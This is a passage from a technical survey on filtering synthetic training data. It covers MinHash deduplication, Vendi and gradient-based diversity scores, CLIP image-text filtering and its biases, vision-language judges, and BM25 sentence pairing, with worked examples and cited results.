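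It starts by treating each text as a set of short word sequences. With sequences of two words, "Write a poem about the sea" has five: "write a", "a poem", "poem about", "about the" and "the sea". "Write a poem about the war" has the same first four and then "the war". The overlap between two sets, called the Jaccard similarity, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both together:

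J = 4 / 6 = 0.67

A hash function then gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. MinHash keeps only the smallest number from each text. The smallest of all six numbers is equally likely to belong to any of the six sequences, and the two texts have the same minimum exactly when that number belongs to one of the four sequences they share. The chance of a match is therefore 4 in 6, which equals the Jaccard similarity.

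Repeating this with 128 hash functions gives each text 128 numbers, and the share that match between two texts is an estimate of J. For these two instructions, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.04. To avoid comparing every pair, a program can divide the 128 numbers into 16 groups of eight and compare only texts that have at least one identical group. The chance that a pair passes is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

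This probability is 95% for a pair with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8, 47% for the two poem instructions, 6% for a pair at 0.5 and 0.1% for a pair at 0.3. The program therefore finds most close copies and skips nearly all unrelated pairs.

Like Rouge-L, MinHash can miss paraphrases that use different words. "Compose verses on the ocean" shares no two-word sequence with either poem instruction, so its similarity to both is 0. Developers can first use MinHash to remove copied wording with little compute, then use embeddings to look for paraphrases among the remaining texts.

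### Why thresholds don't carry over

A similarity threshold is hard to interpret without knowing how similarity was measured. *SeDi-Instruct* and *Dynamic Context Evolution* both use 0.85, but *SeDi-Instruct* measures the proportion of shared words, while *Dynamic Context Evolution* uses a measure based on the angle between two vectors.

Cosine thresholds may not be comparable across embedding models, because the models spread texts out differently. In one run from *Dynamic Context Evolution*, GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote 1,000 packaging ideas in 200 batches with no filter. With an OpenAI embedding model, 10 of the 250 ideas in the last 50 batches (4.0%) had a similarity above 0.85 to an idea in the first 50. When a smaller model called MiniLM embedded the same ideas, 2 of the 250 (0.8%) did.

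The lowest useful similarity threshold also varies. In a filtered set of packaging ideas, the average similarity between the centres of different categories was 0.405. A threshold of 0.3 would have rejected almost every idea in that set after the first few, but it might be reasonable with a model that gives unrelated texts a similarity near 0.

The same threshold also removes different amounts from different data. A threshold of 0.85 removed 5.7% of the packaging ideas and 15.5% of the exam questions generated by GPT-5-mini, but 30.1% of the packaging ideas generated by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of this variation is desirable, since a filter should remove more from a more repetitive generator, but it means that a developer who copies the threshold can't predict how much data will remain.

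The paper tried four thresholds on packaging ideas. It measures variety by giving each accepted idea a score:

variety = (1 − P) × (1 − highest similarity to any stored idea)

P is the generator's estimate of the probability that another model would produce the idea. The table's third column gives the average variety of the last batch as a percentage of the first batch's, and the fourth gives the share of late ideas that closely resemble early ones.

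| Threshold | Ideas kept | Variety retained | Late repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 869 | 27.5% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 950 | 28.5% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 994 | 21.4% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 999 | 25.5% | 2.5% |

The two stricter thresholds retained more variety, but the figures don't rise steadily as the threshold tightens. They are also noisy, because a batch has only five ideas and there was one run at each threshold. Three runs at 0.85 had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The zeros in the first two rows follow from the definition of a repeat as an idea with a similarity above 0.85, since the filter had already rejected those. The result at 0.90 is more informative, because raising the threshold from 0.85 kept 44 more ideas without letting in any late repeats.

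A filter can only discard repeats, so the generator may keep producing them. The full pipeline therefore rewrites the prompt for each batch, listing recent ideas to avoid and categories with few ideas. With Claude Haiku 4.5, this cut the share of rejected ideas from 30.1% to 11.0%.

### More variety, fewer training examples

*Dynamic Context Evolution* tested whether the extra variety was useful by training DeBERTa-base, a small language model, to predict a text's category. The generator supplied the category labels. The paper split each dataset 80/20 into training and test examples and left out categories with fewer than ten examples. The table gives the number of training and test examples, followed by the F1 score in percent. The "limited" columns use the same number of categories for each method within a subject.

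| Subject | Data | Limited: examples | F1 | All categories: examples | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaging | Unfiltered | 245 / 62 | 17.1 | 800 / 200 | 15.2 |
| Packaging | Filters only | 160 / 40 | 15.8 | 754 / 189 | 6.2 |
| Packaging | Full pipeline | 152 / 38 | 19.3 | 760 / 190 | 30.5 |
| Exam questions | Unfiltered | 355 / 89 | 83.8 | 688 / 172 | 33.2 |
| Exam questions | Filters only | 147 / 37 | 43.5 | 508 / 127 | 7.2 |
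| Exam questions | Full pipeline | 54 / 14 | 12.7 | 197 / 50 | 1.2 |
| Writing prompts | Unfiltered | 356 / 89 | 13.2 | 732 / 184 | 15.0 |
| Writing prompts | Filters only | 181 / 46 | 10.8 | 493 / 124 | 22.1 |
| Writing prompts | Full pipeline | 90 / 23 | 14.2 | 196 / 49 | 3.6 |

The full pipeline did best on packaging, and slightly better than unfiltered data on writing prompts when the number of categories was limited. It did far worse on exam questions, which the paper attributes to the small training set. When the threshold was loosened to 0.90, the pipeline produced 164 training and 41 test examples in five categories, and F1 rose from 12.7% to 44.9%.

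Training set size can't be the whole explanation. The classifier trained on all categories at 0.85 had 197 examples, more than the 164, and scored 1.2%. The number of categories probably mattered too. The similarity filter itself didn't remove most of the data. The full pipeline accepted 919 exam questions, but only 247 were in categories large enough to use, apparently because more varied questions were spread over more small categories. Loosening the threshold didn't reliably help. On packaging it left 328 training examples in 22 categories, and F1 fell to 14.2%. On writing prompts it left only 52 training examples, down from 90.

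The scores are also hard to compare because each classifier was tested on examples from its own dataset. In the unfiltered exam questions, 34% of late questions were close copies of early ones, so many test questions probably resembled training questions, which inflates the 83.8% score. A fairer experiment would test every classifier on the same human-written questions.

### The Vendi score

A near-duplicate filter compares examples in pairs, but developers may want to know how varied a whole dataset is. Friedman and Dieng's Vendi score estimates how many examples, all completely different from one another, would have the same variety as the dataset.

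To calculate it for n examples, a program fills in an n-by-n table K with the similarity of each pair divided by n. It then finds the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to 1 and show how the variation is divided among independent directions. The score is

Vendi = exp( −(λ₁ log λ₁ + λ₂ log λ₂ + … + λₙ log λₙ) )

where terms with an eigenvalue of 0 count as 0. If n texts are completely different, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. If they are all identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0 and the score is 1.

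For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A similarity of 0.8 gives eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.1 and a score of 1.38, so the second text adds about 0.4 of a new example. For two identical texts and a third unrelated one, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. The score is slightly below 2 because one of the two distinct texts appears twice.

For 100,000 examples, the full table of pairwise similarities would have 10 billion entries. But if each similarity is the dot product of two vectors of 1,024 numbers, a 1,024 by 1,024 table has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so the calculation is manageable.

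### Measuring variety by gradients

The Vendi score depends on what the vectors represent. In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) replaced embeddings with gradients and called the result G-Vendi. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each model parameter, showing which way a training step would move it.

Suppose a model with parameters θ takes one small training step on example z, with step size η. Its error l on another example z′ then falls by approximately

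η × ∇l(z; θ) · ∇l(z′; θ)

where ∇l is the gradient of the error and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If two examples have similar gradients, training on one also improves the model on the other, so the second adds little. A set with many different gradients should prepare a model for a wider range of tests.

Jung and colleagues compute gradients with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model that needs no extra training. Each gradient has about half a billion numbers. They scale each gradient to a length of 1, then compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which approximately preserves the dot products between gradients. G-Vendi is the Vendi score of these compressed vectors.

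One set might have three problems about a train, a typist and a tap, all of which require dividing 120 by 2. A second set might have three problems about a single train, which require finding its speed, the chance that it is late two days in a row and the number of ways to seat its passengers. In the extreme case where every similarity is 0 or 1, a Vendi score based on topics would be 3 for the first set and 1 for the second, while G-Vendi would be 1 for the first and 3 for the second.

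Jung and colleagues tested this contrast with two sets of 100,000 generated maths problems. A model wrote one set using 10,000 examples and 100 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that change a problem's subject and style. It wrote the other using 100 examples and 10,000 personas. The table shows results for samples of 10,000 problems, with performance measured as accuracy on unfamiliar tests relative to a model trained on a much larger pool.

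| Training set | Performance | G-Vendi | Embedding Vendi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied reasoning | 54.8% | 63.2 | 22.0 |
| Varied personas | 38.2% | 51.9 | 24.5 |

The set that trained the worse model had the higher embedding score. With 50,000 problems, the two sets' embedding scores were almost equal, at 30.8 and 31.2, while performance differed by 21 points. This is an extreme case because the personas set came from only 100 original problems, but it shows how a developer could add new characters and settings without adding much for a model to learn.

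### Which measures predicted performance

For a broader comparison, Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate 1.5 million maths problems and, starting from WANLI examples, 1.5 million inference examples. They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes but varying diversity and trained a model on each, using Llama-3.2-1B for maths and DeBERTa-v3-large for inference. They then tested each trained model on seven out-of-distribution benchmarks.

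The table gives Spearman correlations between each measure and performance. These compare rankings and equal 1 when a measure puts the datasets in the same order as the test results.

| Measure | What it looks at | Maths | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | Variety of gradients | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Skill-set entropy | Variety of reasoning skills, as listed by a language model | 0.81 | – |
| Embedding Vendi | Variety of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
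| Embedding dissimilarity | Average of 1 minus cosine similarity | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Two-word entropy | Variety of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | How surprising the text is to a model | −0.63 | 0.60 |

G-Vendi predicted performance best in both maths and inference, even though it used gradients from a model one-fourteenth the size of the embedding model. Embeddings were still useful, especially for inference. Perplexity was the least reliable measure because more surprising text was associated with worse results in maths but better results in inference.

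The correlation depended somewhat on the gradient model. On sets of 10,000 maths problems, it was 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but 0.77 with a version of the small Qwen model not trained to follow instructions. The relationship with performance was also weaker on in-distribution tests, where dataset size mattered more. On out-of-distribution tests, a varied set of 10,000 problems often beat a less varied set of 100,000.

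A correlation doesn't prove that raising G-Vendi would improve a model, so Jung and colleagues also built a filter based on the same idea. They group existing examples by their gradients, generate new ones and keep only those in the smaller half of the groups. They also require independent answers from the model to agree. This produced 515,000 inference examples, and DeBERTa-v3-large trained on them averaged 74.3% on eight benchmark scores, compared with 65.7% after training on WANLI. The new set was about five times as large and came from a much stronger generator, so the filter can explain only part of that gain.

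Their comparison of maths data is better evidence for the filter. Performance kept rising with gradient filtering, but stopped improving at 50,000 to 100,000 problems with personas or with no diversity filter. Personas gave the best results below 5,000 problems.

*Spokes* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses G-Vendi to choose existing text rather than to filter new examples. It adjusts the selection to directly raise the G-Vendi score of the whole set.

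### Variety in pretraining data

Maths and inference examples are usually used for fine-tuning, which trains an existing language model to do a task. The evidence is weaker for pretraining, the first and largest stage, which uses general text. Niklaus and colleagues had small models from six families rewrite web pages as maths problems, tables, tutorials and lists of questions and answers. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of rewritten and original text, then averaged their scores on 12 benchmarks.

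The table compares the six generators. The first two measures come from 10,000 attempts at writing maths problems. An opening is the first ten characters of a text. The last column averages the benchmark results for all four formats.

| Generator | Different openings | Correct equations | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 57.3% | 16.55 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 68.1% | 14.72 |
| Granite 3 | 1,627 | 61.8% | 14.87 |
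| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 71.6% | 14.79 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 71.1% | 15.54 |
| Qwen 3 | 40 | 78.9% | 14.49 |

SmolLM2 produced the best training data, although its arithmetic was the least accurate and 23% of its maths problems contained no digits. Qwen 3 had the most accurate arithmetic but produced the worst training data. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the difference to "template collapse", in which a generator repeats the same format so consistently that a model trained on its output learns little from further examples. More than three quarters of Qwen 3's texts began with the word "Problem".

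The other four generators fit this explanation less well. Gemma 3 had almost as many openings as SmolLM2 but scored nearly two points lower, while Falcon 3 had the second-highest score with only 476 openings. The rank correlation between openings and scores across all six generators is 0.49, which could easily be chance with so few. SmolLM2 had also been trained specifically to rewrite text, and much of its lead came from one reading-comprehension test.

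Niklaus and colleagues also used Vendi scores based on meaning, and report a statistically significant but weak correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and performance. Hugging Face's 2026 *Synthetic Data Playbook*, a related account of the project, found that educational quality scores were no better at predicting performance. The score of the rewritten text had a correlation of −0.08 with benchmark results, partly because the scoring model gave low scores to tables and question lists that turned out to be good training data.

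According to backlist's summary of the *Synthetic Data Playbook*, most diversity measures did not predict data quality across 83 pretraining experiments, but G-Vendi did. The summary gives no correlations, so it isn't clear how much better G-Vendi predicted quality or which other measures it did better than. Jung and colleagues found strong correlations, but only in fine-tuning on two reasoning tasks, so their results don't show how G-Vendi compares with other measures in pretraining.

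## Checking generated images against their text with CLIP

An image generator can produce a sharp, original picture that doesn't match its prompt. Asked for two dogs on a red sofa, it may draw one dog, or a brown sofa. The prompt then becomes a false caption, and a model trained on the pair learns the wrong association. Developers usually look for such mismatches with CLIP, which measures image-text alignment, or how well a text describes an image. (The term has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human intentions.)

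### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images paired with English text.

Training works in batches. A batch of N pairs allows N² combinations of a picture with a text, of which N are right. Training raises the cosine similarity of the right combinations and lowers that of the others. If s_ij is the similarity between picture i and text j, the loss for picture i is

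loss = −log( exp(100·s_ii) / [exp(100·s_i1) + … + exp(100·s_iN)] )

A similar formula compares each text with all the pictures. CLIP learned the factor of 100 during training, and this factor magnifies small differences in similarity.

The CLIP score of an image-text pair is the cosine similarity between the image and text embeddings, which some papers multiply by 100. Even well-matched pairs score far below 1. Venkatesh and Velury (2026), in *BlendFusion*, measured an average of 0.254 for MS-COCO, a standard collection of photographs with human-written captions.

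As with text embeddings, a threshold chosen for one version of CLIP doesn't carry over to another. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice for DataComp, a contest in which entrants filter the same pool of web images. Keeping the top 30% of the pool takes a threshold of 0.281 with one version of CLIP and 0.243 with a larger one.

### A small ranking example

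Suppose a generator produces three images each for the labels "rose" and "oboe". The scores here are invented, and the last column is explained below.

| Image | Label | What it shows | Score with its label | Best score with another label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | rose | a rose in close-up | 0.31 | 0.24 | 99.9% |
| B | rose | rose bushes behind a fence | 0.27 | 0.25 | 88% |
| C | rose | a tulip | 0.26 | 0.30 | 2% |
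| D | oboe | a musician playing an oboe | 0.26 | 0.23 | 95% |
| E | oboe | an oboe on a table | 0.25 | 0.22 | 95% |
| F | oboe | a clarinet | 0.24 | 0.27 | 5% |

A fixed threshold of 0.28 keeps only image A and removes all the oboes. Lowering it to 0.25 removes only F, so the tulip stays. Keeping the two highest-scoring images for each label gives the right answer, but only because exactly one image in each group is wrong.

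Confidence is the probability CLIP gives to the intended label when it has to choose from a list:

confidence = exp(100 × score with its label) / sum of exp(100 × score) over all the labels

The table uses two labels, the intended one and the next-best match. Keeping images with a confidence above 50% removes the tulip and the clarinet. But confidence only compares the labels on the list. A picture of a dinner plate that scored 0.18 with "rose" and 0.15 with the next-best match would have a confidence of 95%, so it makes sense to require a minimum score too.

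### Edited image pairs

Some generated datasets contain pairs of images, one before an edit and one after. *Not Just Pretty Pictures* (Yuan, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) explains that the image-editing model InstructPix2Pix learned from examples that each contain an original image, an instruction and the edited result. Scoring both images against their captions isn't enough for such data. For example, if the instruction is to turn a horse into a zebra, the second image may match its caption but show the zebra in a different field.

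Directional similarity compares the change in the images with the change in the captions:

directional similarity = cosine similarity of (I₂ − I₁) and (T₂ − T₁)

Here I₁ and I₂ are the CLIP vectors of the images before and after the edit, and T₁ and T₂ are the vectors of their captions. Suppose an edit moves the image vector by 0.3 in the direction of the caption change and by 0.4 at right angles to it. The total movement has length 0.5, so the score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If the generator also redraws the background and the movement at right angles grows to 1.2, the score falls to 0.24.

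Cosine similarity ignores the size of the change, so a barely visible edit in the right direction can score as high as a complete one. A filter for edited pairs therefore also needs to check that the second image fits the second caption.

### Gains from filtering

In *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that a CLIP filter helped when they used generated images to improve CLIP's own classification accuracy. They kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained only the final layer, which assigns the labels. For training data, they generated 2,000 images per class with GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. Some prompts contained just the class name, while others were full sentences from a language model, such as one describing a white airplane above a beach and a city. The sentences made the images more varied but sometimes added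 other objects. The filter removed images when CLIP's confidence in the intended label was low.

The table shows accuracy in percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and EuroSAT, a set of satellite images.

| Generated images used for training | CIFAR-100 | EuroSAT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Class-name prompts | 44.0 | 45.6 |
| Sentence prompts | 44.1 | 53.3 |
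| Sentence prompts, filtered | 44.6 | 54.8 |

The filter added 0.5 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on EuroSAT. When He and colleagues trained on CLIP's probabilities for all the labels instead of a single label per image, the filter added 0.8 and 0.4 points. These gains are small next to the effect of the images. On EuroSAT, more varied prompts added five times as much as the filter. The filter's gain on EuroSAT is surprising, since the CLIP model they were improving had recognised only 37.5% of real satellite images.

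Filtering did not make generated images as informative as real ones. He et al. also trained a network from scratch on 500 generated images for each CIFAR-100 class. It reached 28.7% accuracy, about the same as a network trained on 95 to 100 real images per class.

CLIP filtering has a much larger effect on web data. *The Devil is in the Details* (Yu, Tian and colleagues, 2023) describes a DataComp contest entry that began with about 121 million images and their web captions. Simple rules about the text or the image alone left 96 million pairs, and a model trained on those averaged 27.4% on 38 tests. Filtering by image-text alignment, mostly with CLIP, cut the set to 54 million and raised the average to 32.2%. Web captions are often useless ("thumbnail" is a common one), so this filter had many bad pairs to remove. For generated images, the prompt is usually a sensible sentence and the errors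 are in the picture.

### Filtered images compared with real ones

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* tests whether generated images are better training data than the real images used to train the generator. The generator was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public set of about two billion captioned web images. For each of five classification tasks, the researchers built one training set of generated images and another of real images from LAION-2B. They kept the top 30% of each class by CLIP score in both sets, then trained a CLIP image encoder on each set.

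The real images matched or beat the generated ones on all five tasks. The gap was widest for recognising aircraft models. With a simple classifier fitted on top, the original encoder was right 64.9% of the time. Training on 139,000 generated images raised this to 68.7%, while the same number of real images raised it to 82.7%. 500,000 generated images were needed to match 15,000 real ones.

The comparison shows what the filter missed, but not how much it helped, because both sets went through the same kind of filter. An Airbus A320 has one engine on each wing, but many of the generated A320s had the wrong number of engines or wheels. Three images labelled "flute" plainly did not show a flute, yet they scored 0.285, 0.265 and 0.263, all above the 0.249 that was enough to put a real image in the top 30% for that label.

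On average, the filtered generated images scored at least as high as the real ones, although they were worse for training. One reason may be that Stable Diffusion uses a CLIP text encoder to process its prompts, so the generator and the scoring model have a component in common and may both be affected by its errors.

To separate the effect of bad details from that of blur and other generator artifacts, the researchers passed the real images through Stable Diffusion, which added its artifacts while roughly preserving the content. Training on even slightly altered images lowered accuracy on aircraft. But heavily altered real images were still better for training than images generated from scratch, so the content of the generated images must also have been a problem. CLIP scores did not reliably detect either the artifacts or the problems with content.

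The filter also increases the computing time needed for each usable image. Generating a million images took 64 graphics processors about 12 hours. With 30% of images passing the filter, a million usable images would take about 40 hours.

### Dropping the worst 10, 25 or 50%

Yuan and colleagues compared filtered and unfiltered generated images. They trained a classifier on one style of picture, such as photographs, and tested it on others, such as sketches and cartoons. They used Stable Diffusion to generate extra training images in different styles. On the PACS dataset, which has four styles, images generated from text alone raised accuracy from 62.0% to 83.7%.

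Each generated image had to fit both a class and a style, so Yuan and colleagues gave it two CLIP scores. The two scores had different ranges, so they converted each to a percentile rank and averaged the ranks. Then they removed the worst 10%, 25% or 50% of the images and trained again. None of the three amounts of filtering gave a consistent improvement.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that newer generators make fewer mistakes than GLIDE did, or that their own task differs from the one He and colleagues studied. Averaging the style and class ranks may also have weakened the filter. An excellent sketch of the wrong animal could be at the 95th percentile for style and the 15th for class, which averages to 55, so it would rank above a correct but ordinary sketch at the 50th percentile for both. Using the lower of the two ranks would avoid this.

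Their results also qualify the finding that real images are always at least as good as generated ones. Real images found by searching Stable Diffusion's training data gave 82.9% on PACS, slightly below the generated images. They did better than generated images on Office-Home, a set of everyday objects (70.1% against 67.6%), but worse on DomainNet, a larger collection with six styles (31.1% against 40.8%). Searching for real images works best when the web has many pictures of the required subject in the required style.

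### Finding a better image for each caption

A filter that discards a bad pair also loses a good caption. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SynC*, kept most of the captions and looked for better images among those the generator had already produced. They started with 542,401 generated images and the captions used as prompts, and trained a model to write captions. Their method has four steps:

1. For each caption, find the 15 generated images that fit it best according to SigLIP2, a newer model of the same kind as CLIP.
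2. For each of those images, find the two captions in the whole collection that fit it best.
3. Compare these two captions with the original one, using a model that measures similarity between texts, and give the image the higher of the two scores.
4. Pair the caption with its highest-scoring image, then drop the worst 10% of the new pairs.

If an image was meant to show a boy feeding a goat but shows only a goat, the captions closest to it will probably describe only goats. Because those captions differ from the original caption, the image will get a lower score than one that includes the boy.

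The table gives the results on MS-COCO. CIDEr measures how closely a model's captions match human ones, with more weight on distinctive phrases. The Sieve filter uses a captioning model to describe the image, then compares that description with the original caption. The last column shows the GPU time each method took.

| Method | CIDEr | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 103.8 | – |
| CLIP filter | 104.4 | 0.9 |
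| Sieve | 106.3 | 36.7 |
| SynC | 112.0 | 2.3 |

The CLIP filter raised CIDEr by only 0.6 points, and three of the four other measures fell slightly. Methods that rewrote the captions did worse than no filter, with CIDEr scores from 80.5 to 95.1. This supports the view that the problem was in the images, not the captions.

Most of SynC's gain came from pairing captions with different images. Scoring the original pairs with SigLIP2 gave 104.0, so a newer scoring model didn't help by itself. Allowing captions to move to different images raised this to 108.2, and scoring by retrieved captions raised it to 112.0. Scoring the original pairs by retrieved captions reached only 105.2.

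MS-COCO suits this approach because it has several captions for each photograph, so the pool is likely to contain images generated from similar captions. With 200,000 captions from each of two more varied collections, CIDEr rose from 41.3 to 47.7 for one and from 47.5 to 49.1 for the other. The method should help less when every caption describes something unusual, because no other prompt will have produced a suitable image.

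### When a threshold removes very little

A threshold has little effect if nearly every pair scores above it. Venkatesh and Velury created images by placing virtual cameras around objects in 3D scenes, such as a classroom and a barbershop. Of 51,264 images, 17,332 passed basic checks for brightness and detail. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, then rejected those that would be hard to caption and wrote captions for the remaining 11,224. Finally, the researchers removed pairs with a CLIP score below 0.20.

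The number of pairs removed at this step isn't reported, but it can be estimated from the average and spread of the scores in each scene. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the threshold removed about 6% of the pairs. The share would be around a fifth in a city scene with an average score of 0.235, and close to zero in the classroom, where the average was 0.284. The vision-language model had already rejected 35% of the images it was given.

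A filter may reject few pairs because the data is good or because the threshold is badly chosen. Developers can tell which by checking a sample of pairs just above the threshold. If many of them are wrong, the threshold is too low or the score can't detect that kind of error.

### Captions printed in the picture

CLIP recognizes text in images, so if an image contains the words of its caption, the pair gets a high score even if the picture shows nothing else of interest. Yu and colleagues found web images with this problem, including one captioned "Disney Fantasy deck plan - CruiseMapper" that had a CLIP score of 0.401.

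Yu and colleagues address this by mirroring the image before scoring it. OpenAI did not use mirrored images when training CLIP, so the model reads reversed writing badly, but it can still recognize a mirrored object such as a dog. Mirroring lowered the deck plan's score to 0.079. Yu and colleagues also trained models on data selected with each kind of score, and mirroring was clearly better when they kept the top 40% or less. Each result came from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

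Removing images that contain text can make a model worse at recognizing digits. Yu and colleagues suspected that CLIP filtering had discarded many pictures of numbers, so they put back 1.6 million images containing digits. Accuracy on two digit-recognition tests rose from 12.2% to 30.4%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a test of everyday objects and animals, fell from 32.9% to 31.8%.

A larger model that classifies images more accurately than CLIP was a worse filter, with an average of 33.5% on the 38 tests compared with 35.0% for CLIP. A model's accuracy at recognising images is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness as a filter.

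### Word order, counts and relations

Kim and colleagues note that CLIP tends to capture an image's overall subject and can miss fine details or how the parts fit together. "A dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" contain the same words but describe different pictures, and CLIP is likely to give both captions similar scores with either picture. The same applies to three apples and four apples, or to a cup on a book and a book on a cup.

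CLIP's training method suggests why. Suppose a picture of a dog chasing a cat scores 0.30 with its own caption and 0.15 with each of 999 unrelated captions in the batch. The formula gives the right caption a probability of 99.97%, so the loss is almost zero. CLIP can achieve this just by recognising a dog and a cat, and learning which is chasing which would barely reduce the loss. If the batch also contained the reversed caption, and it scored 0.30 too, the probability would drop to 50% and the loss would rise to 0.69. Random batches of web images rarely contain such a caption.

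This weakness matters more for generated images than for web images. Image generators usually get the main subject right but leave out an object or give it the wrong colour or position. A CLIP filter is better at catching unrelated pictures, which are common on the web but rare in generated data.

### Typical images

CLIP tends to give higher scores to images that show their subject in the usual way. In the ranking example, the close-up of a rose scores higher than the rose bushes behind a fence, although both labels are correct. A rule that keeps the top 30% of each class could fill the "rose" class with close-ups. Generators already overproduce the typical version of a subject, so the filter would worsen that imbalance.

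Hong and colleagues found a related pattern in web data. They compared captions that shared a particular word but mentioned either women or men. Captions with "queen" or "valentines" passed the filter more often if they mentioned women, and captions with "technology" or "career" passed more often if they mentioned men. The filter was thus more likely to keep stereotypical pairings, even though unusual pairings are no less likely to be accurate.

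### Which groups CLIP filtering removes

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp's CLIP filter by applying it to 12.8 million image-text pairs from the web and keeping the top 30%. The filter kept pairs whose captions had words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" less often than pairs whose captions had other identity words.

Amazon's Rekognition software found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 sampled images. It classified 42% more of these faces as male than as female, and 64% more among the images that passed the filter. Images of older women passed less often than those of older men, while images of younger men passed less often than those of younger women. A second method, which grouped faces by their CLIP vectors, also showed a lower pass rate for women (25%) than for men (28%).

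Language made a larger difference. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample, and 48% of them passed the filter. If 30% of the whole sample passed, about 57% of the captions that remained were English. This is to be expected because OpenAI trained CLIP on English text. The filter also removed a larger share of images from websites with non-Western country domains than from those with Western ones.

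Hong and colleagues inferred each group from keywords or software, both of which make mistakes. They also note that the differences may partly come from the websites, because some have more careful captions than others. Generated images have prompts instead of web captions, so the audit's figures don't apply to them. A similar bias could still affect generated data, and a quota for each class wouldn't prevent it. A class such as "doctor" would keep its full number of images, but the filter could remove a larger share of the images of women than of men.

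### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and writes an answer, so a developer can ask it, for example, whether the picture contains exactly three apples. It can also explain its score. This should make it better than CLIP at checking details, but direct comparisons are scarce.

In *Trust the Model*, Toibazar, Al-Badawi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2-VL-2B to score web images with their captions. The model is small enough to run on millions of images with little compute. For the training data, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave 5,000 image-caption pairs a score from 1 to 10 and a reason, and people reviewed the results. The researchers then used the trained model to rate about 20,000 new pairs and kept the 3,500 that scored 9 or 10.

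They trained one captioning model on these pairs and another on all 20,000. For 500 new images, Gemini compared both models' captions with a reference caption and chose the filtered model's caption 59.4% of the time. That is well above chance for 500 comparisons, even though the filtered model was trained on less than a fifth as much data. But the judge had also learned from Gemini what a good caption looks like, so the result may partly reflect Gemini's preferences.

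Toibazar and colleagues used CLIP to check their judge's ratings. Pairs that the judge rated from 1 to 3 had an average CLIP score of 0.27, and those it rated 9 or 10 averaged 0.32. The two methods therefore agree to some extent, but the study did not compare them as filters. A fair comparison would have required training a third captioning model on the 3,500 pairs with the highest CLIP scores. *BlendFusion* did not compare its judge with a CLIP filter either, because the judge rated the images before they had captions.

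Sieve comes closest to a direct comparison on generated images. It uses a vision-language model to describe images instead of scoring them. It beat the CLIP filter by 1.9 CIDEr points but took about 40 times as long. SynC beat the CLIP filter by 7.6 points without using a vision-language model as a judge.

### Selecting for variety as well as fit

After applying a CLIP threshold, Venkatesh and Velury used farthest-point sampling to reduce repetition, which alignment scores can't prevent. They turned each image into a vector with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. They started with a few varied images, then repeatedly added the image whose nearest neighbour among those already chosen was farthest away. This reduced the dataset to 7,500 images.

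A similarity filter can favor badly flawed images because they are unusual, just as it can favor nonsensical instructions in Self-Instruct, so it makes sense to filter for quality first. Venkatesh and Velury judged the finished dataset by its CLIP scores and by software ratings of visual appeal, so the effect on a trained model remains unknown.

Yu and colleagues measured the effect of removing similar images, again on web data. They grouped images by their CLIP vectors and, from each set of close matches, kept only the image with the highest CLIP score. The average on the 38 tests rose from 35.3% to 35.9%. Each figure is the average of at least ten training runs, which varied by about 0.3 points, so the gain is probably real.

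Their whole pipeline reached 36.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best method in the original DataComp paper, which combined a CLIP threshold with a check on image content. Much of that gain came from selecting images similar to the training data for 22 of the tests. That gain would be harder to repeat for a model whose eventual uses are unknown.

A developer could also combine fit and variety in a single score, for example by subtracting a tenth of an image's similarity to the most typical images of its class from its fit score. Suppose that similarity is 0.9 for the close-up rose in the ranking example, 0.4 for the rose bushes and 0.2 for the tulip. Their new scores are 0.22, 0.23 and 0.24. The rose bushes now rank above the close-up, as intended, but the tulip ranks first because it is the least similar to typical rose images. Removing images with low label confidence before calculating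 this score would have excluded the tulip.

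## Choosing similar sentence pairs with BM25

Training a model to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing requires labelled pairs of similar sentences, which near-duplicate filters would remove. In Augmented SBERT, Thakur and colleagues used BM25 to find such pairs. People had written all the sentences in the main experiments, so only the pairings and the silver labels were new.

### Cross-encoders and bi-encoders

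A cross-encoder processes two sentences together and gives the pair a score from 0 to 1. It can compare each word of one sentence with each word of the other, so it can detect that "flights to Rome" and "flights from Rome" differ in a word that changes the meaning. A bi-encoder turns each sentence into an embedding separately, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings.

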